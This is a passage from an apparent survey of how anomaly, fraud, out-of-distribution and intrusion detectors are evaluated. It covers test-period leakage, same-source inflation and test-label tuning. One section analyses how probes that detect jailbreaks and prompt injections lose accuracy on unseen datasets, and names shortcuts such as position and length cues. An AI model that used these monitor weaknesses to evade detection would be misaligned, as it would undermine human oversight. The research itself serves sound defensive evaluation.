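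If these runs used the full graph, random edges would have linked training transactions to test-period ones. If Maganti's explanation is right, those edges should have lowered the score, but it rose by 9 points. Removing every edge left the score almost as low as before. The experiment also doesn't show whether random edges would beat real ones in the model that scored 0.689.

Batch normalisation has not been shown to be the cause, though. It rescales each feature and then applies a learned scale and shift, which could undo much of the effect of a different mean or standard deviation. Maganti also found that the overall distribution of features changed little during the test period.

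Runs from the earlier draft add to the doubt. They trained on random mini-batches of 512 nodes from the whole graph, including the test period. GraphSAGE scored 0.697 in these runs and 0.689 when trained only on the earlier steps. An ordinary neural network that ignores edges scored 0.744 and 0.549. Both networks used batch normalisation, yet including test-period nodes did no harm in these runs and may have helped. The comparison is loose because training on small batches also updates the weights far more often.

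A direct test would be to repeat the paired experiment with layer normalisation, which rescales each node using only that node's own values. Test-period transactions could not then affect training, so any large gap that remained would have to come from some other difference between the runs.

### The collapse after step 42

All of Maganti's models became much worse after step 42. A dark market closed at step 43, and the illicit share of labelled transactions fell from 11.1% to 1.8%, then to 0.3% at step 46. One GraphSAGE model had an average F1 of 0.381 in steps 35 to 42 and 0.028 in steps 43 to 49. (The percentages may be slightly off, since the paper's counts for the individual steps add up to 14,650 labelled test transactions, not 16,670.)

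Maganti attributes the collapse to the lower base rate, arguing that illicit transactions became rarer but otherwise looked much the same. Such a change would reduce a frozen model's precision and F1 without changing its detection rate, but the average detection rate fell from 54% to 9%. At step 49, F1 was only 0.027 even though illicit transactions were again 11.8% of the total.

The illicit transactions had therefore probably changed in kind, but they make up such a small share of the data that the overall distribution of features could stay almost the same. Weber and colleagues had already tried retraining a random forest after every test step on that step's true labels, but it still could not reliably detect new illicit transactions after the closure. This result suggests that retraining on recent labels, which Maganti recommends, may not be enough after such an abrupt change.

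### Earlier results on the Elliptic data

Maganti challenges a consensus that graph networks beat models that use only the transactions' features. According to the paper's table of earlier work, Weber and colleagues trained their graph network transductively and did not report scores by time step. The table lists F1 scores of 0.70 for the graph network and 0.64 for a random forest.

Weber and colleagues, by contrast, describe their training as inductive and plot F1 for each test step. Their random forest was already ahead in 2019, with an F1 of 0.788 using all the features, compared with 0.628 for the basic graph network and 0.705 for a variant that also passes the original features directly to the final layer.

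Training only on earlier steps also leaves information about the test period in the features. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, explain that most of Elliptic's supposedly local features summarise the activity of the Bitcoin addresses involved, including activity in the test period. Transactions that share an address also share these summaries, so a classifier can recognise an address it saw in training, and even the random forest's 0.82 may be too high.

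Liang and colleagues measured a similar problem in Elliptic++, an extension of the dataset that labels addresses as well as transactions. Its address features summarise each address's whole history, and its published train-test split is not chronological. They recomputed the features using only the transactions known at the time of prediction, and tested on addresses that first appeared after the training period. The F1 of a random forest fell from 0.846 to 0.291, and it no longer beat logistic regression, a much simpler method. They changed the features and the split together, so part of this drop reflects the move to later addresses.

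Detectors can also gain same-source access when the same senders appear in the training and test data. In *Who Sent It or How It Moved?*, Uddin (2026) studied Elliptic2, a dataset on which detectors classify small groups of linked transfers. Detectors were scored by average precision, which averages precision over all detection rates. With a random split, a full model scored 0.975. A table of how often each sender had sent funds into suspicious groups in training scored 0.954 without any machine learning. When the test used mostly new senders, the full model's score fell to 0.746.

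The same shortcut hardly matters for transactions in Elliptic++. A model that used only the senders' history scored 0.340, and adding that history to the full model improved its score by less than 0.004. A sender in Elliptic2 is a whole organisation, such as an exchange, which can appear in thousands of labelled groups, whereas a sender in Elliptic++ is a single address. Fewer than half of the Elliptic++ test transactions had a sending address that also appeared in training.

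### When access helps on other graphs

Bazhenov and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison on several industrial datasets. They split the nodes by time and tested every model on the same later nodes, which were either visible or hidden during training. Their networks used layer normalisation, so the later nodes could affect training only through links. The table shows how many points each network's score, out of 100, gained or lost when the later nodes were visible during training. GCN, GAT and GT are three other graph networks. Homophily measures how strongly neighbours tend to share a label.

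| Task | Homophily | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT | GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent websites | 0.32 | +1.4 | +2.1 | +4.5 | +4.1 |
| Banned crowd workers | 0.10 | +14.3 | −13.8 | +14.1 | +11.3 |
| Users who make explicit art | 0.28 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Users' home regions | 0.98 | +5.0 | +8.6 | +7.1 | +7.9 |
| Website topics | 0.55 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

Access to the test part of the graph during training raised the scores for fraudulent websites by 15% to 53%. These gains look smaller in points because the scores without access were only 3 to 14 points. The results for banned workers are unreliable because some scores had a standard deviation of about 10 points across runs. Access made almost no difference for explicit art.

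The home-region results suggest that access to the test part of the graph helps when neighbours share labels and most links persist. Hiding the later users removes many of the links through which the network could learn about a region. But homophily cannot fully explain the gain, because website topics have higher homophily than website fraud and gained less. *GraphUniverse* (2025) found that in simulated graphs, stronger homophily and more links per node raised accuracy under both protocols, with larger gains under the transductive one. The ranking of models also changed between protocols. However, the transductive tests used single graphs and the inductive tests used families of 1,000, so the two protocols did not score the same nodes.

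Whether the data is split randomly or by time often matters more than whether the test nodes are visible during training. On the website fraud task, with the later nodes visible in both cases, the four networks scored 15.6 to 20.5 with a random split and 4.9 to 16.5 with a split by time. For three of them, this drop was larger than the further drop from hiding the later nodes. Part of the drop between splits reflects a change in the base rate, since the score of a constant prediction also fell, from 0.66 to 0.15.

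A mismatch in splits may explain why *GADBench* (2023), a benchmark of graph anomaly detectors, seems to contradict Maganti. On Elliptic, it reports that average precision is lower when models are trained without access to the test part of the graph, at 19.6% rather than 34.8% for GraphSAGE and 76.2% rather than 89.6% for XGB-Graph. XGB-Graph computes fixed summaries of each node's neighbours, then trains decision trees on them. Elliptic has no edges between time steps, so hiding later steps cannot change those summaries for the training transactions. If both tests had used the same split by time, XGB-Graph should have scored about the same in each.

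The 13-point difference therefore probably comes from different splits, and the figures for the other Elliptic models are equally hard to interpret. In the benchmark's main experiments, which it describes as transductive, XGB-Graph scored 77.8% on Elliptic, close to the supposedly inductive figure. On DGraph-Fin, a loan network of 3.7 million users, four of the five models had AUROCs 1.9 to 3.4 points higher with access to the test part of the graph, and the fifth was almost unchanged, but different splits may explain these results too.

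Hiding the test nodes can also prevent the kind of harm described earlier, where a detector learns to treat the batch's anomalies as normal. *Unsupervised Graph Outlier Detection* (2022) trained detectors on graphs with artificial outliers, then tested them on the same graphs with newly generated ones. The paper's own detector, VGOD, scored higher on the new outliers than on those in its training graph, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on four datasets. The paper attributes the improvement to less overfitting. The ordinary nodes were the same in training and testing, so the result doesn't show how VGOD would perform on a new graph.

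Studies of social media bots usually measure how well a detector transfers between communities, so their results combine the effect of training without the test part of the graph with the effect of distribution shift. *TwiBot-22* (2022) divided a Twitter network into ten communities, trained detectors on one and tested them on another. Detectors that used the graph transferred best overall. But GAT, a graph-based detector, beat a detector called LOBO by 3.8 points of accuracy in the ordinary test and trailed it by 2.55 points on average across communities. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) ran a similar test on another network and found that supervised graph detectors transferred poorly. Detectors of malicious access in *KnowGraph* (2024) did well in the transductive setting but fell below an AUROC of 0.9 on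 new data from a shifted distribution.

Abusive-language detectors can also use graphs of authors. *Abusive Language Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports that profiles built from authors' language and their communities improved on the best earlier results. The gain a platform could expect depends on how many later comments come from authors already in the graph. A new account has no history and few links, so the detector would have to judge its first comments mostly by their text.

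A platform that retrains on its current graph every day can legitimately use the links of unlabelled accounts. Bazhenov and colleagues recommend frequent retraining for this reason. As with any refitted monitor, though, the test has to use the graph as it stood at the time of each decision, without any later payments.

### Conformal prediction on a growing graph

New nodes also cause problems for the conformal methods described earlier. These methods can give each item a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee again depends on exchangeability. On a fixed graph, choosing the calibration accounts at random provides exchangeability, because every account's score comes from the same graph.

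Suppose a platform computes its calibration scores in January, and each score averages an account's own risk with that of its neighbours. By February, new accounts have joined and linked to the old ones. A calibration account that had two neighbours in January may now have five, so its stored score differs from the one it would get now. The platform is then comparing new accounts scored on the February graph with calibration scores from the January graph. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2024), in *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, identify this shift as the reason standard conformal prediction fails when a graph gains nodes.

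Recomputing the calibration scores on the February graph would treat old and new accounts alike again, provided that the order in which accounts joined carries no information. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski prove that the usual guarantee can be recovered for graphs whose nodes are exchangeable in this sense, or whose edges are. Their guarantee holds whether the platform makes its prediction when a node arrives or later. Neither kind of exchangeability would hold across an event like the dark market's closure, after which the illicit transactions no longer resembled earlier ones.

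## Detectors fitted on the same source of anomalies they are scored on

The fraud detectors tested on Elliptic2 could score well by recognising senders they had met in training. Similarly, a detector tuned on half of a collection of attacks and scored on the other half could do well by recognising the collection. The most careful measurements of how same-source access affects scores come from image recognition, and studies of malicious-prompt classifiers have found similar drops in scores without that access.

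### Tuning on outlier datasets

An image classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object will give one of those 1,000 labels to any picture, including an X-ray or a page of handwriting. Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs that are unlike the training data. Many detectors use the features of an already trained classifier, which are the numbers it computes from an image before choosing a label, and turn them into one score for how unfamiliar the image is.

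To test a detector, researchers mix familiar images with images from outlier datasets, such as photographs of textures or house numbers. Benchmarks also supply outliers for tuning a detector's settings, and the widely used OpenOOD designates one outlier dataset for this. Some researchers use outliers to train a second model that separates them from familiar images, then test it on other images from the same outlier dataset.

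Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of the resulting gain survives when the outliers come from a new source. They split the familiar images into halves A and B, and each outlier dataset t into halves tₐ and t_b. They then compared two protocols:

- within: fit the detector on A and tₐ, then score it on B and t_b
- hold-out: fit it on A and the first halves of all the other outlier datasets, then score it on B and t_b

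If w(t) and h(t) are the two AUROCs and T is the set of outlier datasets, the average difference is

gap = (1/|T|) Σ [w(t) − h(t)], summed over every t in T.

Both detectors judge the same images, so the gap between their scores comes from the protocol. Lee and Kang call this gap inflation. They measured it with 11 publicly available ImageNet classifiers and five outlier datasets. They also trained six architectures on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, and tested those with six outlier datasets.

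As a baseline, they needed a score with nothing to tune. For each class c, they computed d_c, the squared Mahalanobis distance between an image's features and the average features of that class. Their untuned score, VarRatio, is

log(smallest d_c) − log(variance of d_c across classes).

A familiar image tends to lie close to one class and far from most others. Its smallest distance is therefore low and its distances vary widely, both of which lower the score.

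### How much of the gain survives

The table gives average AUROCs, multiplied by 100. The 13 summary measures include the smallest class distance and the difference between the classifier's two highest outputs.

| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
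| One constant, chosen on the designated dataset | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| One constant, chosen on each test dataset | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary measures | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Neural network on 13 summary measures | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| Linear fit on all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features appears to gain 9.8 points over the untuned score, but the gain falls to 2.5 points when the outliers come from a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1. The gap for this fit was positive on every outlier dataset Lee and Kang report for ImageNet, from 2.8 points on a broad collection of web photographs to 15.1 on the dataset most similar to ImageNet.

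The gap is wider at a fixed threshold. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images, the linear fit on all features detected 95% of ImageNet outliers under the within protocol and 65% under hold-out. On CIFAR-100, it detected 74% and 20%, while the untuned score detected 27%.

Choosing a single constant on the designated dataset produced no gap. The constant sets the weight of the variance of the distances relative to the smallest distance, and one number can hold very little information about a dataset. The designated dataset was also one of the test datasets, which slightly contaminated this test, but the contamination should have created a gap rather than hidden one.

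Lee and Kang's conclusion that every fit beyond this constant fails is too strong for ImageNet. There, the linear fit on all features had a large gap, but it also had the best held-out AUROC in the table and beat the untuned score on all 11 classifiers. A large gap means that the within score is a poor predictor of performance on new sources, but the detector may still be worth using.

### Recognising the dataset instead of novelty

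An ordinary held-out sample can show that a detector has memorised individual images, but not that it has learned to recognise their source, because the held-out images come from it too. If every attack in a collection begins with the same phrase, a monitor that looks for this phrase will do equally well on the fitting data and the held-out data.

Lee and Kang tested this explanation by comparing two versions of the fit. For ImageNet, each image has 1,000 distances, one per class. The first version kept these in a fixed order, so the fit could use the fact that an outlier dataset's images lay near particular classes. Photographs of textures, for instance, might lie near the classes for honeycombs and spider webs. The second version sorted each image's distances from smallest to largest, which kept the same numbers but removed the information about which class each one belonged to.

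With the fixed order, the average gap was 8.3 points on ImageNet and 16.8 on CIFAR-100. Sorting reduced it to 3.1 and 6.8, and the gap shrank for all 17 classifiers. Class identity therefore accounts for more than half of the gap in this comparison. Some of that information was still useful on new datasets, since the ImageNet fits had a slightly higher held-out AUROC with the fixed order than with sorting (90.1 against 88.9). On CIFAR-100, held-out AUROC was lower with the fixed order (76.1 against 80.0).

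A second control compared the 13 summary measures, which do not depend on class identity, with 13 random combinations of the features, which can reveal the class. Both fits had 13 parameters. On ImageNet, the gap was 1.9 points for the summary measures and 10.9 for the random combinations. The random combinations had a held-out AUROC of only 58, so their gap might have been a side effect of poor performance. To check this, Lee and Kang compared two CIFAR-100 fits with almost the same held-out AUROC, about 76. The gap was 4.1 points for the fit whose inputs did not reveal class identity and 16.8 for the fit whose inputs did.

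The number of parameters mattered much less. When Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary measures and increased the parameters from 13 to about 540,000, the ImageNet gap rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the held-out AUROC fell by 0.3. Keeping 13 parameters but switching from sorted to unsorted distances increased the gap by 9.2 points. A small fit is therefore not necessarily safe if its inputs reveal the source.

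Fitting on more outlier datasets narrowed the gap. With unsorted distances, the ImageNet gap fell from 13.7 points when the hold-out fit used one other outlier dataset to 8.3 when it used four. The CIFAR-100 gap fell from 25.9 points with one to 16.8 with five. Both gaps were still falling at the largest number of datasets the benchmarks allowed.

These experiments cannot show how much of the gap comes from accidents of collection, such as image quality, and how much from real differences in content. A detector that learns what textures look like has learned to recognise a particular dataset, but it has also learned to recognise a real kind of outlier, so it might do well on textures photographed by someone else. Separating the two sources of the gap would require several independently collected datasets of the same kind.

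### A formula for the gap

For linear fits, Lee and Kang derive the gap from the positions of the datasets. Suppose the familiar images and the outliers form two clouds of points with the same covariance matrix Σ. Let Δₜ be the displacement from the centre of the familiar cloud to the centre of outlier dataset t. A linear score with weights v separates the clouds by

d′ = vᵀΔₜ / √(vᵀΣv),

which is the difference between their average scores in standard deviations.

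The best weights for dataset t are Σ⁻¹Δₜ. The within protocol can find these weights, and they give a separation of ‖Δₜ‖ = √(ΔₜᵀΣ⁻¹Δₜ), the length of the displacement relative to the spread of the clouds. The hold-out protocol instead finds the best weights for the average displacement of the other datasets. If θₜ is the angle between that average and Δₜ, the separation is only ‖Δₜ‖ cos θₜ. The gap is therefore

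‖Δₜ‖(1 − cos θₜ).

For example, if the displacement has length 2 and the angle is 60°, the separation is 2 under the within protocol and 1 under hold-out. For Gaussian scores, the corresponding AUROCs are 0.92 and 0.76. If all the outlier datasets lay in the same direction, the angle would be zero and the two protocols would give the same AUROC.

Across 274 combinations of inputs and ImageNet classifiers, the predicted and measured gaps had a rank correlation of 0.97. The formula also explains the second control. The summary measures separated the outliers better than the random combinations did, with an average displacement of 1.61 against 0.55. But their cosine was also higher, at 0.89 against 0.40, because different outlier datasets look alike on measures that ignore class identity. In units of d′, the predicted gap is about 0.18 for the summary measures and 0.33 for the random combinations,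 and the measured gaps were 0.17 and 0.41.

A team can compute the formula from its fitting data without running the hold-out protocol. But the calculation requires examples from dataset t, so it cannot predict the gap for an attack source the team has never seen. It only measures how much the known sources have in common.

### The rule from domain generalisation

Research on domain generalisation, which means training on several sources of data (domains) and testing on another, has long had a rule about access to the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, recommend that researchers disclose when they used the test domain to choose the model, and that they limit how often they consult it. Lee and Kang point out that out-of-distribution detection has not adopted this rule.

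Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven image tasks, hiding one domain at a time. For each algorithm, they trained models with 20 random settings and compared ways of choosing among them. When they chose using a sample from the hidden domain instead of held-out data from the training domains, the average accuracy of ordinary training rose from 67.0% to 68.9%. They tested the chosen models on other images from the hidden domain, so the gain came from having data from the same source as the test images.

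The effect was much larger for some algorithms. On a task where the link between a digit's colour and its label changes across domains, access to the hidden domain raised the accuracy of invariant risk minimisation from 51.8% to 70.2%. Its average over all seven tasks was one point below ordinary training when neither had access, and 0.3 points above when both did. If only invariant risk minimisation had been given access, its lead would have been 2.2 points.

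*WOODS* (2022), a time series benchmark, also reports results for models chosen on the test domain because they help explain how an algorithm behaves, but it rejects this method for choosing models in practice.

### Leaving out a dataset of malicious prompts

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied a similar test to classifiers that detect jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI system reads). Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Ordinary cross-validation drew both training and test prompts from every dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trained a probe on all but one dataset, then tested it on the one left out.

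On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. On three other models, it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920. These AUROCs pool scores from separately trained probes, so differences in scale between the probes may account for part of the drop. Accuracy on individual datasets avoids this problem. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table compares a probe tested on held-out prompts from datasets it trained on with probes that had not seen the dataset.

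| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (business emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (context manipulation) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (injections) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

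The Enron emails are all benign, so every error on them is a false positive, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A team applying its monitor to business email for the first time could receive more than twenty times as many false alarms as its tests suggested. These figures only approximate the effect of changing the protocol, because the two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset.

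Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones, so a probe could often get the label right by detecting which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. But single-label datasets don't fully explain the drop in accuracy, which also averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with mixed labels. Fomin also tried seven remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight and removing the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. None raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

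Training on a single source gives worse results. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one malicious dataset and one benign dataset. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from those datasets, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Classifying prompts by counts of words and short phrases worked nearly as well on familiar sources, which suggests that the probes could have relied on wording. When the researchers replaced the harmful part of each request but kept its form, for instance by changing "bomb" to "bread", the probes still flagged most of the now harmless requests.

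Fomin's probes had many more training sources. On Llama-3.1-8B, they detected 91% of AdvBench when only that dataset was left out of training, but just 43% of HarmBench. Leaving out both datasets reduced average detection on the two from 71% to 45%. Much of the earlier success therefore depended on having one of them in training.

Other results show that transfer is difficult. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.79 for its detector when the training and test datasets differ. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) found a simple partial remedy. They appended an instruction asking the language model to classify the user's message, then read the activations at the end of that instruction. On datasets left out of training, this raised AUROC by 3 to 4 points for two models and by less than 1 point for a third.

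### Learning a new attack from a few examples

A monitor may need very few examples to recognise a new family of attacks, as with the changes described earlier to the reference bank of MTK, a jailbreak detector. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) shows that such examples can also cause false alarms that the usual test misses.

Akhi trained a text classifier on synthetic prompts. It was 100% accurate on a random test split but 75.5% on a test that included three attack types absent from training. Flagging every prompt in that test would have scored 66.0%. The classifier detected 18% of obfuscated attacks, which hide an instruction by encoding it or reversing the text. Neither more training data from the familiar types nor a larger model helped consistently.

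Akhi then added 24 examples of obfuscated attacks and attacks split into parts. Accuracy on a test of those two types and ordinary benign prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. But the benign prompts in this test were never obfuscated, and the classifier had learned to flag the encoding itself. In a separate test with new encodings, detection of obfuscated attacks rose from 23% to 96%, but the false-positive rate on harmless prompts encoded the same way rose from 8% to 91%.

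A published classifier from the company deepset had a similar problem, because its training data included the training split of a public injection dataset. On the test split, it detected 98% of the injections and raised no false alarms on 56 legitimate prompts, while three classifiers not trained on that data detected between 22% and 42% of the injections. But the deepset classifier flagged 332 of the 418 benign prompts in Akhi's synthetic set.

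### When the held-out source shares the same clues

Some detectors transfer almost perfectly. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a detection rate of 99.98% on attack families left out of training, with no false positives. *BASIS* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for every pairing of training and test types among six injection types.

These tests hold out one kind of attack, but the training and test data may still share other features. In the leakage study, the benign prompts for training and testing were split at random from the same pool, so a detector could succeed by recognising that pool and flagging everything else. Such a detector would have a high false-positive rate on benign prompts from other sources. The six injection types may also be too similar for results on a held-out type to predict performance on a very different attack.

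In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found a shared clue of this kind in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four applications for AI agents. Injections arrive at predictable points in its conversations and usually make the text longer. A simple classifier using only seven numbers about position and length reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 on applications left out of training. Leaving out whole applications did not expose the shortcut because all four came from the same benchmark.

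The researchers compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without the injection. In new applications, probes trained in the standard way flagged a median of 70% of these harmless moments across six language models. The researchers then added such moments to the training data, along with harmless messages formatted like attacks and attacks without the usual formatting. They also slightly changed the type of linear classifier. The new probes flagged 6% of the harmless moments, but at the same default threshold, detection of attacks written as plain text fell from 95% to 58%.

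## Audits of published anomaly and intrusion detectors

Researchers who publish a detector usually report a few scores per dataset, and sometimes only their code shows how they tuned it. Other researchers have rerun published detectors under different protocols or read the released code to find out what information the tuning used.

### One detector, four F1 scores

Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) showed in *Anomaly Detection* how much a score can change when the detector stays the same. They used a one-class support vector machine, a standard method that learns a boundary around normal data, with its default settings. One of their three datasets was KDD Cup, a collection of network connections, about 80% of which are attacks. They therefore followed common practice and treated attacks as normal and ordinary traffic as the anomaly. This makes the results weak evidence about catching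 intruders, but they still show clearly how the scoring works.

In the first protocol in the table, the clean one, Fourure and colleagues split the data at random, fitted the detector to the normal part of the training set, and set the threshold to flag 20% of the training set, the share that was anomalous. In the second, they moved the training set's anomalies into the test set and flagged as many test items as there were anomalies. The third used 5% of the normal data for testing instead of 20%. The fourth used the threshold with the highest F1 on the test labels. The anomalous shares and the scores for flagging everything follow from the dataset's composition.

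| Protocol | Anomalous share of test set | F1 | F1 from flagging everything | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean split, threshold from training data | 20% | 0.102 | 0.33 | 0.736 |
| All anomalies in test set, threshold from its base rate | 55% | 0.762 | 0.71 | 0.735 |
| Same, with fewer normal test items | 83% | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.735 |
| Same, with the best threshold for the test labels | 83% | 0.971 | 0.91 | 0.737 |

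F1 rose from 0.102 to 0.762 because of both a higher base rate and a new threshold, but their effects can be roughly separated using the published averages. Under the clean protocol, the detector flagged about 20% of the test set, so its precision and detection rate were both about 10% and its false-positive rate was about 22%. If that threshold had stayed fixed while the base rate rose to 55%, F1 would have been only 0.16. Setting the threshold from the test set's base rate would also have made almost no difference on its own, because the clean split gave both sets the same base rate.

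Most of the jump required both changes. Flagging 55% of the items meant lowering the threshold, which raised the detection rate to 76% but the false-positive rate only to 29%. Many anomalies evidently had scores just below the first threshold.

Only the last step, from 0.940 to 0.971, comes from label access alone. The gain looks small because F1 has little room to rise when 83% of the items are anomalous. The best threshold caught nearly all the anomalies and flagged about 30% of the normal items. At the original base rate of 20%, those rates would give an F1 of about 0.62, six times the clean score. That difference would be almost entirely a protocol gap, with little optimism, because a threshold chosen on a test set this large would work about as well on fresh data with the same base rate.

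Readers can sometimes tell from published figures that a team used the test set's base rate. If a detector flags as many items as there are anomalies, the number of false positives equals the number of missed anomalies, so precision, detection rate and F1 are equal.

### Best thresholds or no threshold

Fourure and colleagues recommend reporting only AUROC, which depends on neither the base rate nor a threshold. They still recommend moving all the anomalies into the test set, because this makes AUROC more precise. On a thyroid dataset, the move reduced the standard deviation of AUROC across runs from 0.027 to 0.005 and hardly changed the average.

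Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues (2022), in *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, prefer to compare methods at the threshold that gives each one its highest F1 on the test labels. They reviewed 12 methods and found that some papers matched the threshold to the base rate while others searched for the best threshold. A method with good anomaly scores could therefore lose to a worse method because of its threshold rule. They also put all the anomalies in the test set and use the same test set for every method, so that differences in base rate cannot favour any method.

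Two detectors can have nearly the same F1 at their best thresholds but very different error rates. On a dataset of simulated attacks on a company network, a method called DROCC had an F1 of 0.456 and a one-class support vector machine had 0.454. DROCC detected 99.6% of the attacks with a precision of 29.6%, while the support vector machine detected 30.6% with a precision of 92.5%. Given the share of attacks in the test set, the false-positive rate was about 1% for the support vector machine and about 97% for DROCC, which flagged nearly everything.

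F1 scores from different protocols are not comparable, as Fourure and colleagues argue. Alvarez and colleagues are right that a shared but unsuitable threshold rule can make a good scoring method look bad, and that AUROC can make a detector look too good when anomalies are rare. But finding their best thresholds requires labels, so the resulting scores are best cases. Alvarez and colleagues consider threshold-free measures more informative for practitioners who do not know the base rate. A team choosing a monitor also needs to know the monitor's detection rate at a threshold set from earlier data.

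### Credit for near misses

The rule for counting detections can matter even more than the threshold. Researchers who study time-series anomalies often use point adjustment: if a detector flags any moment of an anomalous period, they count the whole period as detected. They reason that one alert is enough to get someone to look.

Suppose a sensor produces 100,000 readings, including ten attacks that each last 500 readings. A detector that flags 1% of readings at random has an F1 of 0.02, but it has a 99% chance of flagging at least one reading in any given attack. After point adjustment, its detection rate is therefore about 99%, its precision is 84% and its F1 is 0.91.

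Some graph-based intrusion detectors receive similar credit. Provenance-based detectors turn a computer's system logs into a graph whose nodes are processes, files and network connections, and whose edges are events such as a process reading a file. Most learn from benign activity and flag nodes that behave unexpectedly. Researchers usually test them on logs from simulated attacks run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

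Moon and colleagues examined how one such detector, ThreaTrace, scored on CADETS, one of the DARPA hosts. Its 994 alarms had a reported precision of 93.8%, but only seven of the flagged nodes (0.7%) were on ThreaTrace's own list of attack nodes. The reported figure came from a rule that counts a missed attack node as detected if it is within two steps of a detected one. The rule also does not count false alarms within two steps of any attack node.

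Measured precision also depends on which nodes are listed as attack nodes. ThreaTrace's list for CADETS contains 12,852 test nodes, while the list for another detector, Orthrus, contains 46. The same alarms from a detector called MAGIC had a precision of 94.4% with the first list and below 0.1% with the second. Moon and colleagues do not say which list is right. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, favour short lists. They and their co-authors checked the DARPA documentation against the logs by hand and found between 41 and 123 attack nodes per dataset, where earlier work had labelled thousands.

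### Four implementations that use test labels

Moon and colleagues read the released code of nine provenance-based detectors. Four of them used the test labels for tuning:

| Detector | How the released code uses the test labels |
|---|---|
| Orthrus | Keeps the training checkpoint with the best test score |
| Velox | Keeps the training checkpoint with the best test score |
| ThreaTrace | Retrains and prunes its set of models until the test detection rate exceeds 80% and precision exceeds 70% |
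| MAGIC | Picks the threshold that reaches a preset detection rate on the test set |

Four others (Flash, NodLink, CAPTAIN and ProvCTDG) used fixed rules or rules based on training or validation data. The ninth, Kairos, used fixed cut-offs of unknown origin, so Moon and colleagues left its status undecided. Some of this is not clear from the papers alone. For example, MAGIC's paper describes a threshold based on the false-positive rate for benign data, but the released code uses the test labels.

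Moon and colleagues used attack detection precision (ADP), the campaign-based metric described earlier, to measure the effect of choosing checkpoints this way. They go through the nodes from the highest score to the lowest, recording the precision so far and the share of campaigns with at least one correctly flagged node. For each level of precision they keep the largest share, then calculate the area under the resulting curve. A detector that finds every campaign before raising any false alarm has an ADP of 1.

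For example, suppose a detector ranks a node from one of two campaigns first, and the next attack node, from the other campaign, tenth. It finds both campaigns at a precision of 20%, but only one at any higher precision, so its ADP is about 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the second campaign first appeared in 100th place, ADP would fall only to about 0.5. One trained copy of Orthrus had an ADP of 0.501, although its last campaign first appeared in 6,754th place.

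The table gives the average ADP of the 160 trained detectors described earlier, 40 in each row. THEIA is another DARPA host.

| Host and detector | Checkpoint chosen with test labels | Last checkpoint | Checkpoint with lowest benign validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS, Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.280 | 0.297 |
| CADETS, Velox | 0.334 | 0.179 | 0.168 |
| THEIA, Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.274 | 0.277 |
| THEIA, Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.447 |

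Without the test labels, each average fell by roughly half, but the order of the two detectors stayed the same on both hosts. Selection probably had such a large effect because there were few campaigns. CADETS has only three attacks, so ADP there can depend on the ranks of a few nodes, which may change considerably from one checkpoint to the next.

Across a wider set of 30 detector-host combinations, the last checkpoint had a lower ADP than the test-selected one in 26, but the median decrease was only 0.032. Many of these detectors scored close to zero under both rules, so their scores could not fall much. The decrease was often much larger for detectors with better scores. On a third host, for example, Kairos fell from 0.50 to 0.15.

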